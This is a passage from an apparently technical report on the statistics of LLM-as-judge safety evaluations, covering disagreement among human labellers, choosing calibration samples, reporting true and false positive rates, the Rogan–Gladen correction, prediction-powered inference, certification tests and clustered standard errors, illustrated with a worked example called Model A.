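Williams and colleagues' results show how inconsistent human labels can be. They compared five judges with clinicians on 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, including whether an answer matched medical consensus and how much harm it could do. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met with a supervisor to discuss any scores more than one point apart. The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, matched the clinicians on 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient on 8, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8.

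A match required a 95% probability that the judge's expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. This test compares averages, so a judge can pass it while grading many individual answers wrongly if its errors in the two directions cancel out. The errors of Model A's judge cancel out in this way at a violation rate of 50%. Even on the four matched criteria, then, the judge may have graded individual answers differently from the clinicians.

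The clinicians did not agree closely with one another either. Average weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a clinician and a judge. A kappa of 0.22 looks very poor on its own but less so beside 0.32, so papers should report agreement between people next to agreement with the judge.

Pairs of judges agreed more closely, with an average kappa of 0.53, but this does not make them more accurate. On possible demographic bias, virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians' views differed. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and Habli, 2025) proposes sending important verdicts to a person when automatic evaluators disagree. That would catch some errors, but not those the judges share, such as their perfect scores on demographic bias.

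The wording of the criteria may explain part of the poor result. Williams and colleagues contrast their study with OpenAI's HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria they evaluated. HealthBench uses yes-or-no questions written for each case, such as whether the answer names the right dose, whereas the Rwandan study used the same 11 broad criteria throughout. The studies also differ in judges, setting and definition of a match, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence for using narrow questions where a safety standard allows them.

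Some disagreement would remain even with better wording. The published version of Guerdan and colleagues' *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow more than one valid reading, so a person may find several ratings reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why labels differ. People may interpret the item differently, make a mistake, or find both answers reasonable but have to pick one because the form allows only one.

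Suppose ten people label an answer about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Three consider it a violation, three consider it acceptable, and four think either label is reasonable. If the form forces a choice, "violation" could get anywhere from three to seven votes, depending on which label those four pick. Measured against the majority label, a judge that flags the answer would be wrong at three votes and right at seven, although nobody's view of the answer has changed. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying views cannot be recovered from forced choices, even when nobody makes a mistake.

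They recommend letting people mark every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and clearly instructing people to use it when both labels fit. In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form without it.

A case study by Guerdan and colleagues suggests that accounting for people who would accept either label can change which judge looks best. They compared five judges on human toxicity ratings of online comments. The data did not record who would have accepted either label, so they tried different assumptions about the share of "not toxic" ratings where the rater would also have accepted "toxic". If that share was 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the judge chosen by the usual agreement measure, was also the best at reproducing human decisions. At 30%, it reproduced only 55% of them,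 while Mistral Small reproduced 84%. The reversal depends on an untested assumption, which would have been easy to check if the rating form had let people mark both labels as acceptable.

A safety paper can define a judge's error as a disagreement with the majority decision of a stated group of qualified people. This makes the TPR and FPR well defined, but a miss on a response that divided the labellers 2–1 is weaker evidence against the judge than a miss on one that all three called a violation. Papers should keep the responses that divided the labellers, report how many there were, and give the judge's errors on them separately. Williams and colleagues removed 18 cases that their clinicians could not settle. These were a small share of the data, but a judge is most likely to disagree with people on contested cases.

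### Which responses to label

The calibration sample should come from the responses behind the published rate, with the same models, attacks and languages. In the Rwandan study, two of the five judges were clearly further from the clinicians in Kinyarwanda than in English. Labels are expensive. Williams and colleagues paid about $9 for each answer a clinician evaluated, so 200 labels would cost about $1,800. Researchers therefore have to choose which responses to label, and there are three common ways to do it.

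The simplest way to choose responses for human labeling is to draw them at random. In a random sample of 200 of Model A's 500 responses, human labelers would find 20 violations on average, of which the judge would have flagged 18. The sample represents the whole set, so researchers can calculate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) directly from the counts. But violations are rare, so the TPR estimate is imprecise. A TPR of 18 out of 20 has a 95% Wilson interval from 70% to 97%.

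Researchers can also sample by verdict, drawing a fixed number of flagged and unflagged responses. Model A has only 90 flagged responses, so a sample of 100 would require running about 56 more prompts from the same source. Labellers would then find about 50 violations among 100 flagged responses and about one among 100 unflagged ones. To estimate the violation rate, researchers weight each share by how common the verdict is:

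0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1% = 9.8%

The small difference from the true 10% arises because the expected number of misses is 1.2 and labellers can only find a whole number.

The TPR and FPR need the same weights. With them, the TPR is 9.0 ÷ 9.8, or 92%, and the FPR is 10%. Without them, the judge's TPR would be 98% (it caught 50 of 51 violations) and its FPR 34% (it flagged 50 of 149 acceptable responses). Those rates are wrong because flagged responses make up half of the sample but only 18% of the data. A paper that samples by verdict has to say so, or readers who recalculate the rates from its counts will get the wrong answer.

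The main weakness of this design is that its estimate of missed violations depends on a single miss. With one violation in 100 unflagged responses, the exact 95% interval for the share of unflagged responses that are violations runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Unflagged responses are 82% of the total, so misses could add between almost 0 and 4.5 percentage points to the overall violation rate. If exactly half of the flagged responses are violations, the overall rate could be from 9.0% to 13.5%, and the TPR from 67% to almost 100%. Even with no misses in the 100 responses, the exact interval would still reach 3.6%.

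The standard rule for this kind of sample is to divide the labels between flagged and unflagged responses in proportion to each group's share of the data times the standard deviation of its labels. For Model A, this is 0.18 × 0.50 for flagged responses and 0.82 × 0.11 for unflagged ones. Both come to 0.09, so an even split of 100 each is best here for estimating the violation rate. If the judge missed more violations, the unflagged responses would need more labels.

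Some researchers label only flagged responses, which leaves the judge's misses uncounted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did this to save labelling effort. Most unflagged responses are plain refusals, so finding a few misses can mean reading hundreds of them.

| Design | Flagged labels | Violations found | Unflagged labels | Violations found | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36 | 18 | 164 | 2 | 10.0% |
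| By verdict | 100 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 9.8% |
| Flagged only | 90 | 45 | 0 | none visible | 9.0% |

Labelling only Model A's flagged responses gives the same 9.0% as multiplying its flagged rate by the judge's precision, and also omits the five violations the judge missed. Precision is the only measure of the judge that can be estimated from these labels. Every violation in the sample is one the judge caught, so the apparent TPR is 100% however good the judge is. The apparent FPR is also 100%, because every acceptable response in the sample is a false alarm.

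This problem is known in diagnostic medicine as verification bias. It occurs when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination, for instance when doctors biopsy only patients whose scan looked abnormal. Patients whose cancer the scan missed never appear in the figures, so the scan seems to miss fewer cancers than it does. The bias lowers Model A's estimate by only one point because its judge misses few violations. A judge that missed half of them would halve the estimate, and no one could detect the error from the labels.

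Whatever the design, researchers must measure the judge on labels they did not use to develop it. Developers often try several prompts or thresholds and keep the one that agrees best with people, and some of that agreement is luck. Suppose ten versions of a prompt each catch 90% of violations and make independent mistakes. On a sample with 20 violations, there is a 73% chance that at least one version catches all 20. Its developer would then report a TPR of 100% for a judge whose true rate is 90%. Real versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

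Developers should split the labelled responses into two parts before they start building the judge. They should use the second part only once, to measure the judge's errors after fixing its prompt, model and threshold. Any responses that appear as examples in the judge's prompt belong in the first part. Responses to the same request should stay together, because otherwise the judge will be tested on near-copies of responses its developers have already seen.

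### Summarising the judge's errors

Many papers report agreement between the judge and human labels as a percentage. Model A's judge agrees with the human labels on 90% of the 500 responses. A judge that never flagged anything would also reach 90%, because 450 of the responses are acceptable, but it would report a violation rate of zero for every model.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this. It subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance if judge and people gave each label as often as they do now but without regard to the response:

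kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Model A's judge flags 18% of responses and people call 10% violations, so chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90, or 75.6%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) ÷ 0.244, or 0.59. The judge that never flags gets a kappa of 0, so kappa does expose it. However, kappa also changes with the violation rate, even for a judge whose errors stay the same:

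| Violation rate | Agreement, Model A's judge | Agreement, judge that never flags | Kappa, Model A's judge | Youden's J, Model A's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in every row, but its kappa ranges from 0.24 to 0.80. Researchers could raise kappa just by choosing a calibration set with more violations. Kappa also depends on the sampling design. In the sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, the unweighted agreement is 74.5% and kappa is 0.49 for the same judge and model.

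*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which tested a judge that grades answers to surgical patients' questions, reports 93.1% agreement with doctors and a kappa of 0.852. These are strong results, and together they imply chance agreement of about 53%. But readers can't tell from these figures whether the judge's mistakes were mainly misses or false alarms, so they can't tell whether a rate based on its verdicts is too high or too low.

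Another problem with the F1 score, as Collot and colleagues point out, is that it depends on which class a paper treats as positive. For Model A's judge, F1 is 0.64 if violations are the positive class and 0.94 if acceptable responses are. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations the judge labels correctly and the share of acceptable responses it labels correctly. It equals (1 + J)/2, so it ranks judges as J does. Model A's judge scores 90%, and the judge that never flags a response scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is a good way to choose between judges, but like J it combines the two kinds of error in one number.

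Papers should therefore report TPR and FPR separately, with the counts and an interval for each. For Model A, with all 500 responses labelled, the judge flagged 45 of 50 violations (TPR 90%, 95% Wilson interval 79% to 96%) and 45 of 450 acceptable responses (FPR 10%, interval 8% to 13%). Readers can calculate precision, kappa or any other summary from these counts, and can see that the TPR is based on only 50 responses. If the sample was drawn by verdict, the Wilson formula does not apply to the weighted rates. Researchers can instead use a bootstrap, which resamples the labelled responses within each verdict group many times and recalculates the rates each time.

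These rates also need to be separate for each model under test, because one model's responses may be harder for a judge to grade than another's. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that judges' verdicts on French medical answers were sensitive to which system had written them. On biology exam questions, Fiedler found that the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where the interval included zero. A newer judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a higher J for both models, at 0.53 and 0.18, but the gap remained.

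The gap was smaller on mathematics questions. Mistral Large had a J of 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference included zero. Fiedler warns that such a result does not prove the judge treats the two models alike, because a small sample can hide a real difference. Exam answers also differ from responses to harmful requests, so the gaps may be a different size for safety judges. Researchers can measure those gaps only by labelling some responses from every model they compare.

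## Correcting the rate and its interval

Once researchers have measured a judge's TPR and FPR, they can estimate the violation rate that people would have found by reading every response. The correction is one line of algebra, but its uncertainty is harder to calculate because the error rates are estimated from a limited number of labels. For Model A, the margin of error for the corrected rate is more than twice that for the flagged rate.

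### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists faced this problem first. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and worked out how to correct it.

The correction takes the straight line from the first section, flagged rate = FPR + J × violation rate, and solves it for the violation rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing by J:

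corrected rate = (flagged rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For Model A, this is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, the rate that people found.

The formula fails when TPR equals FPR, because the judge then flags the same share of responses whatever the violation rate. It still works when TPR is below FPR, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues illustrate in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a safety paper, though, a negative J (TPR minus FPR) more likely means that someone has swapped the labels.

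Lee and colleagues apply the correction to language-model judges and extend it to judges with more than two verdicts, such as "refusal", "partial help" and "full help". They replace the two error rates with a table that gives, for each true category, the share of responses the judge puts in each category. Inverting this table corrects all the shares at once. They tested the extension on 1,000 simulated conference papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that tended to avoid the extremes. There were 250 true "weak accepts", but the judge's verdicts gave 312 on average and the corrected estimate was 265. The correction removed most of the overcount but raised the estimate's standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. More categories require more labels, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging the rare ones.

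### The interval around the corrected rate

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate, the FPR and the TPR. Suppose that researchers measure the errors of Model A's judge on 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled acceptable responses, separate from the 500 responses behind the flagged rate. The judge flags 90 of the violations and 10 of the acceptable responses. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

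[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] ÷ J²

Here *p* is the flagged rate, *n* is the number of responses used to calculate it, and *θ* is the corrected rate. The calibration sample contains *m*₀ acceptable responses and *m*₁ violations. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Each term is the ordinary variance of one estimated share, multiplied by the square of how much the corrected rate changes per unit change in that share. If the measured FPR is one point too high, Model A's corrected rate is about 1.1 points too low, because (1 − *θ*)/J is 0.9/0.8. The same error in the TPR lowers the corrected rate by only about 0.1 points, because *θ*/J is 0.1/0.8.

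| Source of uncertainty | Term before dividing by J² | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 500 responses | 0.000295 | 29% |
| FPR, from 100 acceptable responses | 0.000729 | 71% |
| TPR, from 100 violations | 0.000009 | under 1% |

The terms add up to 0.001033. Dividing by 0.64 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.0 points. The flagged rate was 18.0% ± 3.4 points, and the corrected rate is 10.0% ± 7.9 points, an interval from 2.1% to 17.9%.

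This simple interval is less reliable in small samples, so Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version from veterinary statistics. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict for each class in the calibration sample, and about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the main set. It also shifts the interval's centre slightly. For Model A, the adjusted interval runs from 0.7% to 17.1%. The two versions are close here but can differ more when there are few labels, so researchers should report which one they used.

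Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels. The judge missed 30% of violations and flagged 10% of acceptable responses. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few rates where the missed violations and false flags roughly cancelled.

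They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often people preferred each of six models. In each of 100 random splits of the data, 10% of the human votes served as the calibration sample. The correction brought the average error close to zero, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

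### Where more labels help

Most of Model A's uncertainty comes from the FPR, so further spending should go there first:

| Change to the study | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | ± 7.9 points |
| 400 labelled violations instead of 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| Unlimited new prompts for the judge to grade | ± 6.7 points |
| 400 labelled acceptable responses instead of 100 | ± 5.4 points |

Adding new prompts requires no human labels, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about the judge. Labelling more violations barely narrows the interval, because at a 10% violation rate the judge's true positive rate affects few responses.

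For a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing them between the classes. In this report's terms, the number of acceptable responses should be about

*m*₀ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √(FPR ÷ (1 − TPR)) × *m*₁

Researchers first label a small pilot sample, such as ten responses of each kind, to estimate rough error rates, then use the rule to allocate the rest. For Model A, the rule gives 164 acceptable responses and 36 violations out of 200, which narrows the margin from 7.9 to 6.8 points. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges. Minimising the variance directly gives a margin of 6.7 points, with 180 acceptable responses and 20 violations. A random sample of 200 of Model A's responses would have the same mix on average, so searching for extra violations would not help in this case.

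Finding violations by reading random responses would also waste a lot of effort. At a violation rate of 10%, people would have to read about 1,000 responses to find 100 violations. Those 1,000 labels would be enough to estimate the violation rate to within ±1.9 points without any judge.

Even 200 random labels give a narrower interval when used alone than when used for the correction. Their margin is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/200), or 4.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the correction at its best allocation. Lee and colleagues derive when the correction gives the smaller variance, assuming unlimited judged responses and a calibration sample with the natural mix of classes. If the judge is 90% accurate on both classes, the correction has the smaller variance only when the violation rate is between about 17% and 83%. At Model A's rate of 10%, the judge would need to be about 93% accurate on each class,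 and at a rate of 2%, about 98%.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of general instructions, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Both benchmarks measure preferences, so neither result shows how many safety judges would meet the condition.

The correction is therefore most useful when suitable labels already exist or when one set of labels can serve several evaluations. Whether researchers can share labels across models depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on each model.

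### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge differently. It starts with the violation rate in a random sample that people have labelled and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on a larger set of unlabelled responses. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, and Fiedler both describe a refinement called PPI++, which gives the adjustment a weight *λ*:

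estimate = human rate + *λ* × (flagged rate in unlabelled set − flagged rate in labelled sample)

The adjustment works because both flagged rates come from the same judge and the same kind of response. If the labelled sample happens to contain a larger share of violations than the unlabelled set, the judge will tend to flag a larger share of it too, and the adjustment will lower the estimate.

Suppose people label 200 further responses from Model A, drawn at random, and find 24 violations (12%). The judge flags 40 of these responses (20%), compared with 18% of the original 500. This suggests that the labelled sample contains slightly too many violations. The original form of PPI gives full weight (*λ* = 1) to the difference between the judge's two rates, so the estimate is 12% + (18% − 20%) = 10%. With a weight of 0.35, the estimate is 11.3%.

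The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, because the two flagged rates are equal on average. But the weight affects its variance. A larger weight removes more of the luck in the labelled sample but adds more of the judge's noise. Dorner and colleagues give the weight with the smallest variance:

*λ* = covariance of human and judge labels ÷ [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge labels]

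Here *n* is the number of labelled responses and *N* is the number of unlabelled ones. The covariance is *θ*(1 − *θ*)J, which for Model A is 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. With 200 labelled and 500 unlabelled responses, the best weight is 0.072 ÷ (1.4 × 0.148), or about 0.35. In practice, researchers estimate this weight from the labelled sample.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same formula. When it uses the same random labels, it is algebraically identical to a weight of 1/J, which for Model A is 1.25. This puts all the methods on one scale:

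| Method | Weight on the judge | Margin with 200 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ± 4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.35 | ± 3.5 points |
| PPI with full weight | 1 | ± 5.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.25 | ± 6.7 points |

Giving the judge's grades full weight makes the estimate less precise than using human labels alone, because the judge adds more noise than it removes. Dorner and colleagues show that the best weight never gives a larger variance than human labels alone, but this holds exactly only when researchers know the weight rather than estimate it.

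PPI++ needs a random sample of the responses under evaluation, so the earlier calibration sample of 100 violations and 100 acceptable responses would be unsuitable. Human graders labeled 50% of that sample as violations, and the judge also flagged 50% of it, so PPI++ with a weight of 0.35 would give 50% + 0.35 × (18% − 50%), or 38.8%. With a weight of 1, it would give 18%, the raw flagged rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 10%, because it uses the labels only to estimate the TPR and FPR.

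Lee and colleagues show the same contrast in simulations. They kept the judge's error rates and the test set's accuracy fixed, and varied the accuracy in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. Their preference for it is therefore compatible with the narrower margins of error of PPI++. Researchers should use PPI++ if they have labels for a random sample of outputs from the model under evaluation. If their labeled data has a different share of violations, they need the Rogan–Gladen correction and evidence that the judge's error rates carry over to the test set.

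### How many labels a judge can save

Adding Model A's judge to 200 random labels gives the same precision as about 277 labels without a judge. More unlabelled responses would help up to a point. Dorner and colleagues show that the best possible multiplier is

1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between human and judge labels. For Model A, *ρ*² is 0.39 and the limit is 1.64, so even with unlimited judged responses the 200 labels would be worth no more than 328. No other unbiased method can beat PPI++ with the best weight in this setting, where people label a random sample and the method uses only the yes-or-no labels of the humans and the judge.

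Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better at their task than the model is at its own. In a safety evaluation, this means the judge agrees with people at least half the time but is wrong at least as often as the model commits violations. Then *ρ*² is at most one half, and the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. Model A is exactly on the boundary, since 10% of its responses are violations and its judge is wrong on 10% of responses.

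This condition is easier to meet for safer models. If Model A's violation rate fell to 2% and its judge kept the same error rates, the limit would drop from 1.64 to 1.14. At a violation rate of 50%, the limit would be 2.78 and the condition would no longer hold. An automatic judge therefore saves the fewest labels on models with the rarest violations, where people have to read the most responses to find a violation.

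In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the multiplier stayed below two except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. On MMLU it was often well below two. Dorner and colleagues note that an essentially equivalent method from 2018 improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of the time.

The bound rises to 2/*ε* if a judge makes only a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, so a judge that was wrong on 2% of Model A's responses could in principle do up to ten times better than human labels alone. It is plausible for a judge to make so many fewer mistakes than the model when a safety standard is easier to check than to obey. A judge that returns a probability instead of a verdict also helps, as it did in the MMLU experiments, though the multiplier stayed below two for models as strong as the judge. Sampling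 different kinds of response separately may help a little more.

The theorem doesn't cover error rates known from elsewhere. If a large existing dataset gave the exact TPR and FPR of Model A's judge, the 500 verdicts alone would give a corrected rate of 10% ± 4.2 points, and more prompts would narrow the interval without new labels. But researchers would have to assume that those error rates apply to Model A's responses.

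### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the question is whether a model's violation rate is below an agreed limit, for example before a release. Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a test for this. The test assumes that the rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data make this unlikely. It aims to limit the probability of certifying an unsafe model, usually to at most 5%.

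The test first translates the limit on violations into a limit on flags. For a limit *α*, a model exactly at the limit would have an expected flagged rate of

*α*′ = FPR + J × *α*

It then subtracts a safety margin for sampling error. For a 5% risk, the model passes if its flagged rate is below

*α*′ − 1.645 × √[*α*′(1 − *α*′)/*n* + *α*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *α*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀]

The terms under the square root correspond to those in the variance of the corrected rate. A small calibration sample increases the safety margin, which makes the test harder to pass.

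Suppose the limit for Model A is 20%, with 100 labels in each class. A model at the limit would have an expected flagged rate of 26%. Subtracting the safety margin of 5.2 points gives a threshold of 20.8%, so Model A passes with a flagged rate of 18%. If the limit were 15%, the threshold would be 16.8% and Model A would fail. A test that treated every verdict as correct would reject Model A even at the 20% limit, because it would require a flagged rate below 17.1%. With a judge that misses many violations, such as Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's data, such a test would certify unsafe models.

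The test can have low power, meaning that it often fails to certify a safe model. With a true violation rate of 10% and a limit of 15%, Model A would pass about 35% of the time. A test based on 200 random human labels and no judge would pass it about 64% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge improves power:

J² > [*α*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*R* + (1 − *α*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *R*)] ÷ [*R*(1 − *R*)]

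Here *R* is the true violation rate. For Model A and a limit of 15%, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 1.03, so human labels alone are better.

Their experiments covered simulated data, toxic comments, hate speech and responses to harmful requests. All the methods they compared kept the risk of certifying an unsafe model near the chosen 5%. When the judge was good, the judge-based test had more power than one using human labels alone, but PPI usually had even more. Neither matched an ideal version of the test that used the judge's exact TPR and FPR. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and argue that their test is still useful because it shows how the judge's errors affect the decision.

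In the abstract, Feng and colleagues promise to control the error in finite samples, but their theorem only bounds the risk by the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor when there are very few labels or failures are rare, as is common in safety work, and suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

### When correction makes the estimate worse

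A weak judge makes the corrected rate almost useless. The variance contains a division by J², so halving J roughly quadruples the variance even before the judge's less certain error rates add more. The table shows five judges grading 500 responses with a true violation rate of 10%, with 100 labels in each class:

| TPR | FPR | J | Flagged rate | Margin of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.97 | 12% | ± 4.0 points |
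| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 18% | ± 7.9 points |
| 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 30% | ± 17 points |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 42% | ± 49 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 46% | ± 99 points |

The first row uses the error rates measured in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. The judge in the last row is about as weak as the average judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and its interval includes every rate from 0% to 100%. Fiedler found the same problem in real data, where the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible range when J was close to zero for Gemma 3 12B on biology questions.

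PPI++ works better with a weak judge because the best weight on the judge's verdicts falls towards zero as J does, so the estimate depends increasingly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology data, it was the most accurate method overall for estimating each model's score. It still can't add information that the verdicts lack, and Fiedler advises weakening the claim when J is low instead of switching methods until one gives a good result.

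Correction can also produce impossible rates. If Model A's judge had flagged 8% of responses, the corrected rate would be (0.08 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or −2.5%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, says that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. When violations are rare, sampling error alone can produce a negative estimate. With 500 responses and an FPR measured on 100 labels, a model with a true rate of 1% would get one about 40% of the time.

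Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0% and 100%. Papers that do this should also give the original estimate, because a bare "0%" looks like evidence that the model never commits violations. In the example above, the data are compatible with any rate up to about 5.6%. Researchers who average results over several test sets should use the original estimates, since replacing negative values with zero raises the average.

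More serious errors arise when the calibration labels come from different data than the evaluation. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the violation rate to differ between the two datasets, but it requires the same TPR and FPR. If researchers measured the FPR on a set full of plain refusals and got 3% instead of 10%, Model A's corrected rate would be 17.2%, almost as far from the true rate of 10% as the flagged rate is. If they measured it on unusually difficult responses and got 16%, the corrected rate would be 2.7%. More labels of the wrong kind would not help. With enough of them to fix the FPR at 16%, the interval would run from 0% to about 7.3% and exclude the true rate.

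The variance formula would not reveal this mistake. If the judge's error rates differ between identifiable kinds of response, such as short and long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates within each group, correcting each group separately and averaging the results. Each group then has fewer labels, so this makes sense only when the differences are large enough to affect the result.

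Correction can raise the total error even when the labels are suitable. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by Greiner, in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and correction reduces the first while increasing the second. The next table gives its square root for Model A's judge, with 500 responses and 100 labels in each class:

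| True violation rate | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points | 3.9 points |

For this judge, correcting the flagged rate halves the typical error when the true rate is 10% but nearly doubles it at 50%, where false alarms and misses cancel out. Correction increases the error when the true rate is between about 34% and 66%. It can also increase the error at 10% if there are too few labels. With 15 labels in each class, it would raise the typical error from 8.2 points to 9.0.

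This is a reason to collect more labels, but a weak reason to report only the flagged rate, because researchers need labels to find out whether the judge's errors cancel out.

### Printing both rates

A paper that reports a corrected rate should print the flagged rate next to it. The flagged rate records what the judge did, and it doesn't change if someone later finds mistakes in the calibration labels. If the paper also gives the TPR, the FPR, and the counts behind all four rates, readers can repeat the correction or apply better error rates. They can also see how far the correction moved the result. A change from 18% to 10% deserves more scrutiny than a change from 18% to 17%.

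Any claim about how often the model breaks the standard should give the corrected rate first, because the flagged rate measures how often the judge flags a response. For Model A, authors could write: "The estimated violation rate is 10.0% after Rogan–Gladen correction (95% interval 2.1% to 17.9%). The judge flagged 90 of 500 responses (18.0%, 95% interval 14.6% to 21.4%). We measured the judge's errors on 100 violations and 100 acceptable responses." Under Fiedler's reporting checklist, authors should also name the correction method and state which sources of randomness the interval covers.

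If J is so low that the corrected interval covers almost every possible rate, the paper should say that the violation rate can't be estimated from the judge's verdicts. A random sample of human labels can still give an estimate. For Model A, 100 random labels would give a margin of about 5.9 points, smaller than the 7.9 points from correcting the judge's rate with 200 labels split equally between the classes.

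Without labels, researchers can report only the flagged rate and should call it that. The data support "Llama Guard 2 flagged 18% of responses" but not "18% of responses were harmful." A paper that reports an attack success rate should likewise say that a judge counted the successes, because readers will otherwise assume the attacks succeeded. Researchers may still give an ordinary confidence interval if they describe it as an interval for the flagged rate. They shouldn't borrow a TPR and FPR from another paper to produce a single corrected figure.

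## Choosing sample sizes and comparing models

The intervals for Model A assume 500 independent responses from a single model. Many safety papers instead run a few scenarios many times, which provides less information than running the same number of separate prompts. Most also compare several models, and these comparisons can be wrong because a judge may be more accurate on one model's responses than on another's.

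### What to count for each model

"n = 500" might mean 500 different prompts, 25 prompts run 20 times each, or whatever remained after some responses were dropped. Papers should therefore report, for every model, the number of distinct prompts, runs per prompt, responses graded, responses dropped, and responses with human labels. Model A had 500 distinct prompts, one run per prompt, 500 graded responses, none dropped, and 200 further responses with human labels (100 violations and 100 acceptable).

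A report should give the counts separately for each model because they often differ. If the software failed on 40 of one model's responses and none of another's, the two models' rates are based on different sets of prompts.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Suppose that researchers test an AI agent on 25 scenarios and run each one 20 times. A model that breaks the standard in one run of a scenario is likely to do so in others, so the runs partly repeat the same information. The within-scenario correlation measures the overlap. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs of a scenario get the same verdict. The equivalent number of independent responses is

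effective *n* = responses ÷ [1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.3, this is 500 ÷ 6.7, or about 75. The table shows how the same 500 responses could be divided, with a flagged rate of 18% and the same correlation throughout:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective *n* | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 75 | ± 8.7 points |
| 50 | 10 | 135 | ± 6.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 227 | ± 5.0 points |
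| 250 | 2 | 385 | ± 3.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ± 3.4 points |

Adding runs to the first design would hardly help, because even with unlimited runs, 25 scenarios would give only as much precision as about 83 independent responses (25 ÷ 0.3).

Miller brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language model evaluations. For every pair of responses in the same cluster, the method multiplies their deviations from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If responses in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens.

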